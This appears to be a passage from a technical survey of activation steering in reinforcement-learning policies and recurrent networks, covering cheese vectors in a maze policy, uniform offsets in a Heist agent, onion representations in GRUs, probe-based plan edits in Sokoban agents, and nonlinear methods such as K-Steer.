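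Some evidence goes against the simplest version of this idea. The best value for channel 55 alone was about nine times its usual level, so at least some increases above 0.6 in that channel still affect the later layers. But when Mini and colleagues edited all 11 channels together, the best value was only +1.0, so the combined signal may still saturate. The median probability before the edit was already 0.81, so in many mazes it could not rise much. It could have risen much more in mazes where the mouse normally ignored the cheese, but adding the vector did not help there either. Perhaps the later layers only detect whether cheese is present, and the distances determine whether the mouse pursues it.

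None of the published measurements separates these possibilities. Mini and colleagues reported action probabilities rather than logits, and they did not measure the slope J(h)v. One test would be to add the cheese vector in a maze without cheese, and another would be to subtract the top-right vector in a maze that already has a path to the corner. Both edits should work if the failed edits fail because the signal is already fully present or absent. Mini and colleagues ran a crude version of the first test when they edited single activations in mazes without cheese, and the added cheese signal did attract the mouse.

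Several channels redundantly carry the cheese's location, but their effects differ. A member of the team described them as gates to slightly different computations, each encouraging cheese-seeking under somewhat different conditions. This would explain why editing one channel gives partial control and editing eleven gives a little more. Redundancy cannot explain why adding the cheese vector fails, because that vector covers all 32,768 activations at a layer through which all the information must pass. It therefore includes every cheese signal at that depth, whether or not anyone has identified it.

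The cheese vector depends on where the cheese is, which explains why it transfers poorly between mazes. But subtracting it works along much of the mouse's route, far from the starting square where Mini and colleagues computed it, while adding it fails in the same mazes. The idea that a vector is valid only near the state it came from is therefore also not enough to explain these results.

### Other policies and later work

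Turner repeated the cheese-vector subtraction on the other policies that Langosco and colleagues had trained. He judged from the plots that it worked in every policy that ever went out of its way to reach cheese, although the result was ambiguous for the 2 × 2 policy and less clean for the 14 × 14 one. The 1 × 1 policy never sought cheese, so there was no cheese-seeking to suppress. Because the policies share an architecture and a game, repeating the subtraction tests whether the original result was a fluke of training more than it tests how general the method is.

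*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* independently re-analyses the 5 × 5 network, focusing on its last convolutional layer. It compares two mazes that differ by one wall, so the mouse must go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. The summed activations of channel 121 were high when the way to the cheese was up. When the cheese was in its training region and the sum was above 30, up was almost certainly the correct move. When the cheese was elsewhere and the sum was above 30, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time, but this usually took it away from the cheese.

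Setting channel 121 to zero confirmed that the channel affects behaviour. In 1,000 mazes of 15 × 15 squares with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse found the cheese in 52% with the edit, up from 40% without it. The edit helped in 15.7% of mazes and hurt in 3.5%. By this layer, the network has turned locations into recommended directions, so removing the "up" recommendation helps when the cheese is at the bottom and would presumably hurt when it is at the top.

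Other channels in the layer also favour particular directions. Zeroing 16 of them at once, in a single maze, changed many action probabilities, but the mouse still went to the cheese. This may be another sign of redundancy, although the re-analysis calls the test weak because some of those channels are never near zero in normal operation.

There is little evidence from other games. Wei, in *The Algebraic Value-Editing Conjecture in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, but left the planned replication with a "key vector" to future work. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* studies a policy with five convolutional layers instead of 15, following a simplification by Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) in *Understanding RL Vision*. The smaller network was easier to analyse but no easier to steer with vectors. Vectors meant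 to steer the agent toward or away from an object worked far less well than shifting all the activations in a layer by the same amount. The report gives no figures for the vectors, so it is unclear whether they failed in one direction or both.

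## When the size of an activation, not its direction, carries the goal

The five-layer policy that difference vectors steered poorly plays Heist, a game from the same collection as the maze. A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town examined how this policy chooses between several objects. Adding the same number to every activation in a layer could switch the agent from one key to another, and the number's size and sign determined which key it went for.

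### Four objects, the same channels

In Heist, the agent has to reach a gem behind up to three locks. It collects a blue, a green and a red key, always in that order, and each key opens the lock of its colour. The author trained the policy with PPO for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of generated levels, because this small network did not learn the game from the usual few hundred fixed ones. In levels without locks, where the trained agent could walk straight to the gem, it still collects the blue key first about 93% of the time.

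To find out how the network represents its current target, the author built a T-shaped maze with one object at the end of an arm and ran the policy through it once. At every step, the author recorded the activations for four versions of the image that differed only in the object (blue key, green key, red key or gem), then averaged each channel over all its grid positions.

The channels that varied most responded to all four objects but at different levels, and no channel was reserved for one object. A plot of one of these channels over the episode shows four curves of nearly the same shape, one above the other. The correlation between these curves averaged 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in the deeper layer conv4a.

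The correlations between the curves are weaker evidence than they look, because the four recordings have the same walls and the same agent path and differ in only one object. The curves would move together under almost any encoding, so the gaps between them are more informative.

### Is a level a non-linear encoding?

Suppose a single activation m is 0 for the gem, 1 for the red key, 2 for the green key and 3 for the blue key. A yes-or-no linear probe for "green" would fail, because it can only split the line at one point, and green has other objects on both sides. But a linear probe that chooses between all four objects can succeed. If it gives the gem a score of 0, the red key m − 0.5, the green key 2m − 2 and the blue key 3m − 4.5, then the gem scores highest at m = 0, the red key at m = 1, the green key at m = 2 and the blue key at m = 3.

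In the Heist agent, linear probes identified the current target with 96.6% accuracy at conv2a, 99.3% at conv3a and 97.6% at conv4a. A linear probe can therefore easily read the target from a whole layer, so the agent is not a clear case of non-linear encoding. Steering is still difficult when different activation levels stand for different targets. In the example, the direction from gem to blue passes through red and green, so an edit of the wrong size selects the wrong object.

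Two of the probe results are hard to believe. At conv1a, the earliest layer, the probe scored only 20%, about chance, yet some individual channels in that layer detected the blue key, the red key or the gem with over 90% accuracy. A probe that reads the whole layer could match any one of those channels by ignoring the rest, so either its training failed or the two figures measure different things, such as whether a blue key is visible and whether it is the current target. The probe for the direction of movement also fell to chance in the last layer, even though most of the information needed to choose a move must already be there.

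### Adding one number to a whole layer

The author tested the effect of activation levels in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, with the objects in random order. The edit added the same number, the offset, to every activation in a layer.

| Layer | Offset | Object | How often the agent went for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
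| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key | 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem | 12.2% |

The gem was the hardest target. Offsets at conv4a steered the agent to it in at most 3% of runs, while offsets at conv1a did so in up to 50%. The author suggests that an edit this early bypasses the learned order because the network has not yet combined its information about the objects. At large offsets the agent more often collected nothing, though it could generally still navigate.

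The response to the offset is not monotone. At conv4a, the blue key comes first in at most 48% of runs with an offset of −5.8, in 93% with an offset of zero, and in at most 6% with an offset of +4.8. Each object has its own best offset, and increasing the offset does not make the agent pursue one object more strongly.

In the passage example, a response that rose and then fell needed a crease in the network. With more than two options, even a linear readout can produce this pattern. In the scores above, raising m always raises the score for green, but beyond m = 2.5 the score for blue is higher. The probability of green therefore rises and then falls, although every score is linear in m. We can't tell from the Heist results which of the two mechanisms is at work, because they include the object collected but not the logits.

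They also do not fit a single scale of levels. At conv4a, green and red lie on opposite sides of blue, although red follows green in the game. At conv2a, the best offset for red is positive. The author found the useful values by trying many and cautions that it is hard to predict which value will produce which target.

A uniform offset is itself linear steering, because it adds αv to the activations, where every entry of v is 1. The thesis therefore shows only that its difference vectors did much worse than this one, not that the Heist agent is hard to steer with fixed vectors.

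At least two explanations for the gap don't involve non-linearity. The first is location. A difference vector made by swapping one object mostly changes the activations around that object, much as the cheese vector did in the single-goal maze policy, so it may fail when the object is elsewhere. A uniform offset changes every position equally and so preserves the differences between positions in that layer, which may be why the agent could still navigate. The second is strength. The author tested the offset over a wide range of strengths, and a fair comparison would do the same for the difference vectors. A third vector, equally long but with random signs, would help show whether the uniform direction is special or whether many large edits would change the target.

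### Negative activations as a map

The author then tracked channel averages through complete episodes and found that they jumped upward whenever the agent collected something. In channel 18 of conv4a, the average rose from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 at the end. The averages jumped because strongly negative activations covered the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and each such region moved close to zero once the agent had collected the object there. The author calls this spatial gating.

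This could explain the positive offsets, because raising all the activations makes the layer resemble a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. An offset of +4.8 covers about 40% of the total rise in channel 18, so its size is plausible. This does not explain the negative offsets, which push the activations below their level at the start of the game, where blue should still be the target. The author is not sure why the agent goes for the red key instead, but speculates that some kind of wraparound is involved.

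In a more direct test, the author held the activations at zero in three arms of the cross maze. The walls were unchanged, so the agent could still walk anywhere, but it went to the object in the remaining arm in every test. When the author shuffled the objects between the arms, the agent still avoided those three arms, whatever they contained.

Removing channels from the edit one at a time left 13 of the layer's 32 that still gave 100% avoidance in every arm. Leaving out any one of these 13 reduced the success rate by up to 25%, but other sets of channels might work equally well.

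Clamping changes the activations by an amount that depends on their current values, so it is not linear steering. Like setting h to 3 in the passage example, it cannot overshoot. Clamping to zero also resembles a situation that occurs in ordinary play, because zero is within the normal range and is roughly the value a region takes once the agent has finished with it.

The test with shuffled objects shows that clamping controls where the agent goes, regardless of what is there. This supports the idea that activations mark places worth visiting, but it is not evidence that one level means "green key" and another "red key". The thesis nonetheless treats clamping as its strongest causal evidence that magnitude selects the target.

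It is also unclear how the later layers could use the map. A ReLU directly after the layer would turn both −12.6 and −0.8 into zero, so the size of a negative activation would make no difference. Clamping could then work only by removing positive activations from the region. The gating account, as stated, requires the negative values to reach the next layer in some form.

### A check with sparse autoencoders

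Individual channels might respond to every object only because each object has its own direction, spread over many channels, so that each channel shows a mixture. Researchers often look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs a layer's activations as a combination of learned features, called latents. It has more latents than the layer has channels, and its training penalises using many of them at once.

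The author trained five autoencoders on each of conv3a and conv4a, with four times as many latents as channels. When the autoencoders' output replaced the original activations, the agent performed at 102% of its original level for conv3a and 99.6% for conv4a. Like the channels, the latents responded to several objects at different activation levels, and the author concluded that the objects really do share channels.

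That conclusion depends on how sparse the latents were, which the published summary doesn't report. With four latents for every channel and almost perfect reconstruction, the autoencoder could have nearly copied the channels, and its latents would then show the same pattern. The linear probes are also evidence against a strong version of the conclusion, because they found directions that distinguish the objects almost perfectly.

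The author also set single channels and single latents to chosen values at one grid position, in a maze with all four objects. Different ranges of values redirected the agent toward different objects, which is the most direct support for the idea that activation levels identify objects. However, most of the values that worked were well above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. The author accepts that these edits exploit the structure of the weights rather than reproduce the network's normal operation, and gives a similar warning about the offsets. It is also unclear how a very high value at one position can attract the agent if the network normally marks its destinations with negative values.

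All these results come from one compressed network in one game, most of them from a single training checkpoint. The gating pattern also appeared at other checkpoints, but the roles of individual channels changed. A larger network might solve Heist differently, and the author considers replication in other games and architectures the most important next step.

### Sequences stored by size in recurrent networks

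Stronger evidence for encoding by size comes from outside reinforcement learning. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained recurrent networks to read up to nine random tokens from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them in order. The training was supervised, so these networks are not policies and never received a reward. Networks with 48 to 1,024 hidden units repeated 95–100% of new sequences without a mistake.

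The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update their hidden state by

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ uₜ

where uₜ is new content computed from the current token and the previous state, zₜ is a gate with values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. In the largest network, different gates closed sharply at different positions in the sequence, so each token remained in its own group of units. In a 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually and together. Each new token therefore entered the same units at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call the result an onion representation, because the network has to peel off the largest layer before it can read the next.

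A single number can store a sequence of tokens. If token A is +1, token B is −1, and the scale is multiplied by 0.4 at each position (the factor used in a toy model in the paper), the sequence ABA becomes 1 − 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.76. The network decodes this number by its sign. It is positive, so the network outputs A and subtracts 1, leaving −0.24. This is negative, so it outputs B and subtracts −0.4, leaving 0.16. This is positive, so it outputs A. The method works because all later tokens together add up to less than 0.67 of the current token's size, so they can't reverse its sign.

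From the smallest stored number to the largest, the eight possible sequences are BBB, BBA, BAB, BAA, ABB, ABA, AAB and AAA. As the number grows, the second token changes from B to A, back to B and back to A. A linear probe has only one threshold, so it can classify the second token correctly in at most six of the eight sequences. No direction represents the second token, even though the stored number determines the whole sequence.

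Editing has a similar problem. Changing the second token from B to A requires adding 0.8, and the same change to the third token requires adding 0.32. Both edits have the same direction, and their size determines which token changes. Adding 0.32 to ABA, whose third token is already A, gives 1.08, which decodes as AAB. The edit was meant to set the third token to A, but it changed that token to B and also changed the second token.

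Csordás and colleagues tested three edits on the trained networks. For the first, they learned a rotation of the hidden state and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position in the sequence. They then replaced the coordinates of the chosen positions with those from another sequence. The second edit did the same for pairs of neighbouring tokens. The onion edit instead computes

h′ = h + sⱼ ⊙ (E[new] − E[old]), with sⱼ = gγʲ + βj + b

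where E holds one learned vector per token, j is the position, and g, γ, β and b are learned numbers for each unit. The table shows how often the network then produced exactly the intended sequence.

| Hidden units | Replace one position's coordinates | Replace a pair's coordinates | Onion edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
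| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison because both edits changed one token at a time, whereas the single-position edit usually had to change several at once. The gap is still very large in the two smallest networks. When Csordás and colleagues fixed γ and β at 1, which removes the exponential change in scale, the onion edit's accuracy fell to 21%.

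The onion edit also works in the large networks, which keep each token in separate coordinates, so its success alone does not prove that a network uses an onion representation. The evidence that the small networks use one also depends on the other edits failing in them. A control makes it unlikely that those edits failed because the search method was too weak for small networks. Csordás and colleagues trained 64-unit networks that did not receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence, which makes peeling much harder. In these networks, the pair edit succeeded 95% of the time and the onion edit only 41%.

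In the original 64-unit networks, a linear probe recovered the whole sequence 1% of the time and a small non-linear network 4%. A probe that removed one token at a time reached 97%. Making a probe non-linear was therefore not enough without the right procedure.

Despite the non-linear encoding, the onion edit only adds a vector. For a given position, old token and new token, that vector is the same whatever the rest of the sequence contains. With 30 tokens and nine positions, there are 7,830 such vectors, all built from 30 token vectors and one rule for the scale. The usual assumption that α sets how strongly a single concept is expressed fails in these networks, where α acts more like an address that selects the position to edit. The Heist offsets behave somewhat similarly, since their size selects the key.

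It is unclear how often trained policies store information this way. Onion representations appeared only when 270 combinations of token and position had to fit into a few dozen units. They suit information that the network needs in a fixed order, so a policy might use them to work through a memorised series of moves, but not if it needs access to any part of its memory at any time. The peeling also requires the network to receive its last output as an input. Many recurrent policies do not receive their last action, although the next observation often reveals it.

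## Plans that can be read but only partly changed in Sokoban agents

Unlike the recurrent networks that memorised token sequences, a recurrent policy that plays Sokoban stores its plan in a form that linear probes can read. The probes can predict which way each box will move, and adding their vectors to the activations can change the agent's route. This worked in up to 98.8% of cases in simple levels built to test this, but in difficult levels a related edit changed the agent's own moves as intended only 7.1% of the time.

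### The game and the agent

Each Sokoban level has four boxes and four targets. The agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a box that reaches a corner stays there. One wrong push can therefore make the level unsolvable (a deadlock), so the agent needs to choose its early moves with much later ones in mind.

Bush and colleagues studied a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) agent. An LSTM is a recurrent network whose gates control what it keeps in memory and what it outputs. A ConvLSTM updates its memory with convolutions, so the memory stays laid out like the board. Each layer carries two grids of numbers, a cell state c and an output h, from step to step. The agent has no separate model of the game to plan with, but it solves more of the difficult levels if the experimenter makes it wait a few steps before its first move.

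Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two properties of each square. The agent probe predicts the direction in which the agent will next step onto the square, and the box probe predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Both can also output "never". Each probe's input is only the 32 cell-state numbers for that square in one layer. The F1 score measures a probe's accuracy by combining the share of its positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases that it correctly identifies. For the four directions, the agent probe scored between 72 and 84 out of 100 and the box probe between 80 and 93, depending on the direction and layer. Probes given only the square's contents scored zero for most directions.

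The plan is organised by place rather than by time. Bush and colleagues trained probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's action a given number of steps later, but these probes did only slightly better than probes trained on the observation. An edit therefore has to specify what should happen at a square, because no clear direction represents "move left in five steps".

### Steering toward a longer route

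To test whether the plan controls behaviour, Bush and colleagues built two types of level, each with a short route and a long one. In the first type, the agent can take either route to reach the boxes. In the second, three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by either route. The researchers designed 25 levels of each type and rotated and reflected them to make eight versions of each, so the 200 levels per type are not all independent.

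The unedited agent takes the short route. To change this, Bush and colleagues added the probe's vector for "never" to every square of the short route at every step. They also added the vector for the desired direction to the first square of the long route, until the agent or box had passed it. Each addition has the form

c(x, y) ← c(x, y) + w

where c(x, y) is the cell state at one square and w is the probe's weight vector for the chosen answer. This is linear steering with a strength of 1, but with different vectors at different squares. The edit succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table shows the average success rate and standard deviation over five trained probes and five sets of random vectors of similar length.

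| Route to change | Layer | Probe vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 1 | 94.6% (± 0.5) | 33.7% (± 32.7) |
| Agent's path | 2 | 90.1% (± 1.9) | 29.8% (± 36.8) |
| Agent's path | 3 | 98.8% (± 0.0) | 27.8% (± 37.9) |
| Box's path | 1 | 56.2% (± 1.4) | 31.5% (± 13.9) |
| Box's path | 2 | 72.7% (± 1.1) | 30.9% (± 25.8) |
| Box's path | 3 | 80.6% (± 2.4) | 4.1% (± 5.4) |

The random vectors gave very uneven results. For the agent's path in the third layer, their average success rate was 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9, so at least one of the five sets must have succeeded in 69% of levels or more. Part of the success probably comes from disturbing the right squares, whatever the direction of the vector. With only two routes available, disrupting the short one may be enough to send the agent along the long one. The box edits in the third layer are better evidence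 that the direction matters, because random vectors almost always failed there.

Bush and colleagues also multiplied the vectors by different strengths, α. Success fell when α was too low or too high. Marking a second or third square of the long route helped at low strengths and hurt at high ones. They suggest that weak edits barely change the plan, while strong ones push the activations off-distribution, with each extra square adding to the disturbance. A readout whose response rises and then falls, as in the passage example, could produce the same pattern, and success rates alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

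When the researchers left out the "never" vectors, success fell for box routes and fell much more for the agent's path. They infer that the agent's path depends more on which squares to avoid, while box routes depend more on the marked directions. The result also shows that marking the start of a new route is often not enough to displace an old one.

Another 200 levels tested whether an edit could improve the agent's play. In these levels, the agent normally pushes a box into the entrance of a corridor and cuts itself off from another box at the far end. It solved none of them without help, but solved most when it was made to wait before moving. Adding a vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the box out of the way, let it solve some without waiting.

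Success in these levels depended strongly on the layer. In the second layer, agent vectors worked well, but box vectors did no better than random ones. In the third, box vectors were much more successful than agent vectors. Yet the second layer was where the box probe was most accurate, and where the same kind of box edit had changed the route in 72.7% of the two-route levels. Neither an accurate probe nor success in one kind of level was enough to predict that an edit would work in another kind.

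### A minimal edit for difficult levels

Levels with two ready-made routes are a favourable test. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues used ordinary levels from the hard set of a public benchmark, which a greedy player cannot solve. They trained their own DRC agent and gave their probes both c and h from all three layers, a total of 192 numbers per square. Their box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

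Adding a fixed multiple of a probe's vector raises its logit by the same amount in every state, which may be too little in one and too much in another. Taufeeque and colleagues instead looked for the smallest change that brings the logit up to a target value, τ:

minimise ‖h′ − h‖² subject to p·h′ ≥ τ

Here h stands for all the activations that the probe reads, h′ for the edited activations and p for the probe's vector. Any change to h has a part along p and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part makes the edit larger without affecting the logit, so the smallest edit must have the form h′ = h + kp. Its logit is p·h + k‖p‖², which equals τ when k = (τ − p·h)/‖p‖². If the logit is already at or above τ, no change is necessary. Together, these two cases give

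h′ = h + max(0, τ − p·h) p/‖p‖²

With p = (3, 4), h = (1, 0) and τ = 28, the logit starts at 3 and ‖p‖² is 25. The edit therefore adds p once, which gives h′ = (4, 4) and a logit of 12 + 16 = 28. If the logit had started at 18, the edit would have added only 0.4p.

Taufeeque and colleagues use α for the logit's target value, not for a multiplier like the steering strength. The edit is always along p, but its size depends on the current activations, so it acts as a clamp that can only raise the logit. For the direction probes, they also set the competing answers' logits to zero. Because probe vectors can overlap, changing one logit can move the others, so the single-logit formula does not by itself give all the desired values at once.

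They measured each edit's causal effect on the next action. They report that hard levels required the minimal edit because adding the probe vector had no causal effect there.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average causal effect | Best-case causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
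| Which target the agent fills next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The researchers tried all three alternatives to the agent's original direction. The average success rate counts every attempt, while the best-case rate counts a success if any of the three worked. Agent edits had an average success rate of 7.1%, or 0.213 successes per three attempts. At least one of the three succeeded in 20.7% of cases, so two alternatives hardly ever worked in the same situation. When any box edit worked, an average of about 1.8 of the three directions did.

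The rankings by F1 score and by causal effect can be usefully compared, although the two measure different things and subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. The probe for the next box was slightly more accurate than the one for the agent's direction, but editing with it had less effect. Box directions were the only property that was both easy to read and fairly easy to change.

The strength of the intervention mattered here too. Taufeeque and colleagues searched for the best target for each probe and settled on 30 for box directions and 10 for agent directions. Low targets often failed to change the action, and high ones could make the agent act randomly. Random actions will sometimes match the intended one, but the published results don't include a baseline for how often random vectors succeeded, which matters most where success rates are low.

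### Deadlocks and replanning

Many failed box edits would have led to an obvious deadlock. A box against a wall can only slide along it, so pushing it there creates a deadlock if its target is not along that wall. The agent usually avoided such pushes even when the edit was meant to cause them. This explains much of the difference between the average and the best case, because the best case needs only one direction that avoids a deadlock.

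The agent also tended to abandon the new plan as soon as the edit stopped. In a nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues used the box probe to set the direction for each of the first four steps. The agent followed all four, but switched to a shorter route at the fifth step, when there was no edit.

An edit could last through replanning when the agent had no better alternative. In a level with two equally good paths, the unedited agent went right for three steps, came back and went left. Editing the agent's directions along one path during the first step alone made it take that path without turning back.

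If the edit is repeated at every step, the new plan does not have to last by itself, and a controller that checks the agent's progress could also correct the agent when it strays. Bush and colleagues kept adding the "never" vectors until the end of the episode, so their success rates do not show how long the new plan would have lasted without repeated edits.

Taufeeque and colleagues suggest one cause for both the deadlocks and the replanning. They edited only the square that currently held the box, target or agent, so the activations for other squares still encoded the old plan. The network might then combine the new first move with later moves that do not fit it.

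### How the network builds its plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of the same network to see what it does with these activations. The output h has 32 channels in each of three layers, 96 in total. The researchers inspected all 96 and found 20 that become active on squares where a box will move in a particular direction, 10 that do the same for the agent and 29 that combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels.

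The researchers tested the labels by erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step and letting the network recompute those channels. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. The path channels therefore carry much of the information that the agent needs from one step to the next.

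The network starts a plan by activating path channels near the boxes, agent and targets. Its convolutions then extend the paths one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until they meet. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and can erase it, so an alternative can form. When two directions are both active at the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one remains.

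Taufeeque and colleagues tested this competition in a level with two equally good routes. After they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes remained active. The competition creates a threshold for steering. An edit that leaves the new direction weaker than the old one may fade over the following updates, while a slightly larger edit can reverse the outcome.

They also tested the negative values. When they made the values at a wall positive in one large level, the network planned a route through the wall. In a test with transitions from 512 levels, the same change stopped the neighbouring part of a plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold distant moves and 48.9% for channels that hold imminent ones. An edit that points a box toward an obstacle may fade in the same way, although they did not trace how the network avoids deadlocks.

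The gates add another dependence on the current state. At each update, the network computes

c ← f ⊙ c + i ⊙ j

h = o ⊙ tanh(c)

It calculates f, i, j and o from the observation and earlier activations. The gates f and j lie between 0 and 1, while i and o lie between −1 and 1.

Suppose one box must go right from a square now and another must later go down from the same square. A long-term channel holds "down" until the first move is over. It already sends a signal to the short-term "down" channel, partly through o, but the pending "right" move keeps j near zero there. Let i = 1 and let the old cell state be zero. Raising o from 0 to 0.8 then increases h by about 0.02 if j is 0.02, but by 0.57 if j is 0.9. The same addition to a long-term channel can therefore have almost no effect before the first move and a large effect after it.

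### Better edits with the same network

Taufeeque and colleagues then edited the channels directly, without probes. They again counted an edit as successful if the agent took any of the alternative actions, so the best-case probe results are the right comparison for these edits.

| What they edited | Causal effect |
|---|---|
| Box directions, with a probe | 82.5% (± 2.5) |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% (± 2.1) |
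| Agent directions, with a probe | 20.7% (± 0.7) |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% (± 2.1) |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% (± 1.9) |
| Next-action channels at the agent's square | 98.9% (± 0.4) |
| Next-action channels across the whole grid | 99.7% (± 0.2) |

The next-action channels hold only the agent's next move. One set extracts it from the plan at the agent's square, and the other spreads it across the grid for the final layers to use. Their near-perfect scores show that an experimenter can choose the agent's next move, but not that the agent will then follow a new plan. The scores also fit the general rule that edits have more predictable effects near the output.

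The researchers conclude that probes find a representation that predicts the plan but does not cause it, because the probes also give weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. The minimal edit changes those channels too. In the example with p = (3, 4), the logit rose by 25, with 9 from the first activation and 16 from the second. If the network used only the first, 64% of the increase would have had no effect on the action.

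The results support this conclusion better for the agent than for boxes. Editing the agent channels instead of using the probe raised the causal effect from 20.7% to 53.2%, so a poorly chosen vector probably accounts for much of the original failure. For boxes, the uncertainty ranges overlap, and the probe worked almost as well as the channels. The comparison is also inexact, because the probe results come from hard levels and the channel results probably from medium ones.

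### Why an accurate probe can give little control

Both the channel edits and Bush and colleagues' edits changed the agent's path, so the network does use the agent's planned directions, but only in some situations. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the agent-movement channels affect the action only when the agent is not pushing a box. During a push, the agent's direction follows from the plan for the box. Their tests included pushes, which lowers the measured causal effect even if the edit works whenever the agent is walking freely.

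This also helps explain why Bush and colleagues had a success rate of 98.8% and Taufeeque and colleagues one of 7.1%. Bush and colleagues changed the agent's path to a region that held all the boxes, so it had no box to push on the way. They also suppressed the entire short route and compared only two options. Taufeeque and colleagues asked for specific moves at many points in hard levels, where an alternative could run into a wall or conflict with a necessary push. The two teams also used separately trained networks, so the difference in success cannot be attributed to the edits alone.

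Some evidence supports the idea that unedited squares contradict the new plan. Bush and colleagues had more success when they edited the short route as well as the start of the long one. The 2025 analysis gives a stronger example, from a level with one path of 13 squares and another of 7. The researchers wrote all but two squares of each path into the initial activations, and the network completed both paths and chose the longer one. When they left three squares of the long path unfinished and two of the short one, it chose the short path.

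The network therefore normally finds short routes because they take fewer updates to connect, not because it compares the lengths of complete paths. It can take a long path if most of that path is already present. In the nearly empty level, each edit specified only the current move, and the agent soon returned to a shorter route. This suggests that an edit should write a connected route instead of a single move if it is to last. One level is little evidence, however, and nobody appears to have tested this systematically in hard levels.

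Redundancy, which also limited edits in the maze policy, may be another source of contradiction. Taufeeque and colleagues found several channels for each direction, spread over the layers, so changing only one may leave copies of the old plan. It may also matter whether an edit changes the cell state c or the hidden state h. When they replaced the cell state carried into each step with its average, performance fell by 21%, but doing the same to h left the agent unable to solve any level. In this network, editing only the carried cell state would leave most of the old plan intact. Bush and colleagues edited the cell state successfully, so this need not hold for every DRC agent.

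Non-linear processing also contributes to the failures, because the gates and the competition between directions make the effect of an edit depend on what else is active. But the plan is encoded almost linearly, and editing the right channels often changes the next action without a curved path or a complicated formula. The experiments show that choosing better channels can fix many of the failures. None of them measured how the action logits respond to the same vector at different strengths and in different states, so it is unclear from them how many failures non-linearity causes.

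Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels and extension patterns, and mostly similar competition, in four other DRC networks trained from different random seeds. They did not repeat the causal edits in those networks. Their account of the original network does not explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why slightly changing an obstacle's shape or moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan.

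## Edits that follow curved or state-dependent paths

In the Sokoban agents, choosing better channels fixed many edits that had failed. Better channels cannot help when no single vector works in every state, as with a goal stored on a circle. Several recent methods therefore let the edit depend on the current activations. K-Steer follows the gradient of a classifier, Curveball moves activations along a curve, MetaSteer changes the network's attention weights, and COAST multiplies the activations by a matrix.

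Most of the evidence for these methods comes from language models. The evidence for COAST comes from robot policies, but those policies learned largely by imitating demonstrations rather than from reward.

### Predicting when a fixed vector will be unreliable

These methods take more work than adding a vector, so it helps to know in advance where a vector is likely to fail. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested difference vectors on Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of two-choice questions, each about one behaviour or personality trait. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences of the individual training pairs pointed in similar directions, measured by their cosine similarity with the averaged vector. It was also more reliable when the positive and negative examples were well separated along that vector. An experimenter can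 check both properties before steering.

Braun concludes that steering vectors are unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The circle fits this explanation, because the vectors for a quarter turn from east and from north have a cosine similarity of zero, and the quarter-turn vectors from all four compass points average to zero.

But noise also lowers the agreement between pairs. Suppose every difference consists of the same signal, of length 1, plus unrelated noise of length 3. A single difference then has a cosine similarity of about 0.33 with the average of 100 pairs, even though that average has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the signal. Low agreement is therefore a warning sign, but it does not show that the representation is curved.

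Braun also built vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. This makes it less likely that an unlucky choice of prompts caused the failures.

### K-Steer: following a classifier's gradient

K-Steer, which Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Linear Steering*, starts from labelled activations, such as those of a language model answering in one of six tones. The researchers train a small network c, with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units, to predict the label from the activations. When the model runs, the edit is

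h ← h − α∇L(c(h))

where L is the classifier's average logit for the labels to avoid minus its average logit for the labels to promote. The experimenter can take one step or several, usually with a shrinking α.

If c were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere and K-Steer would be ordinary linear steering. Because c is a ReLU network, its gradient is constant within each linear region and changes from one region to the next. A single step therefore adds one of many fixed vectors, depending on which region the activations are in, and an edit needs repeated steps to follow a bent path.

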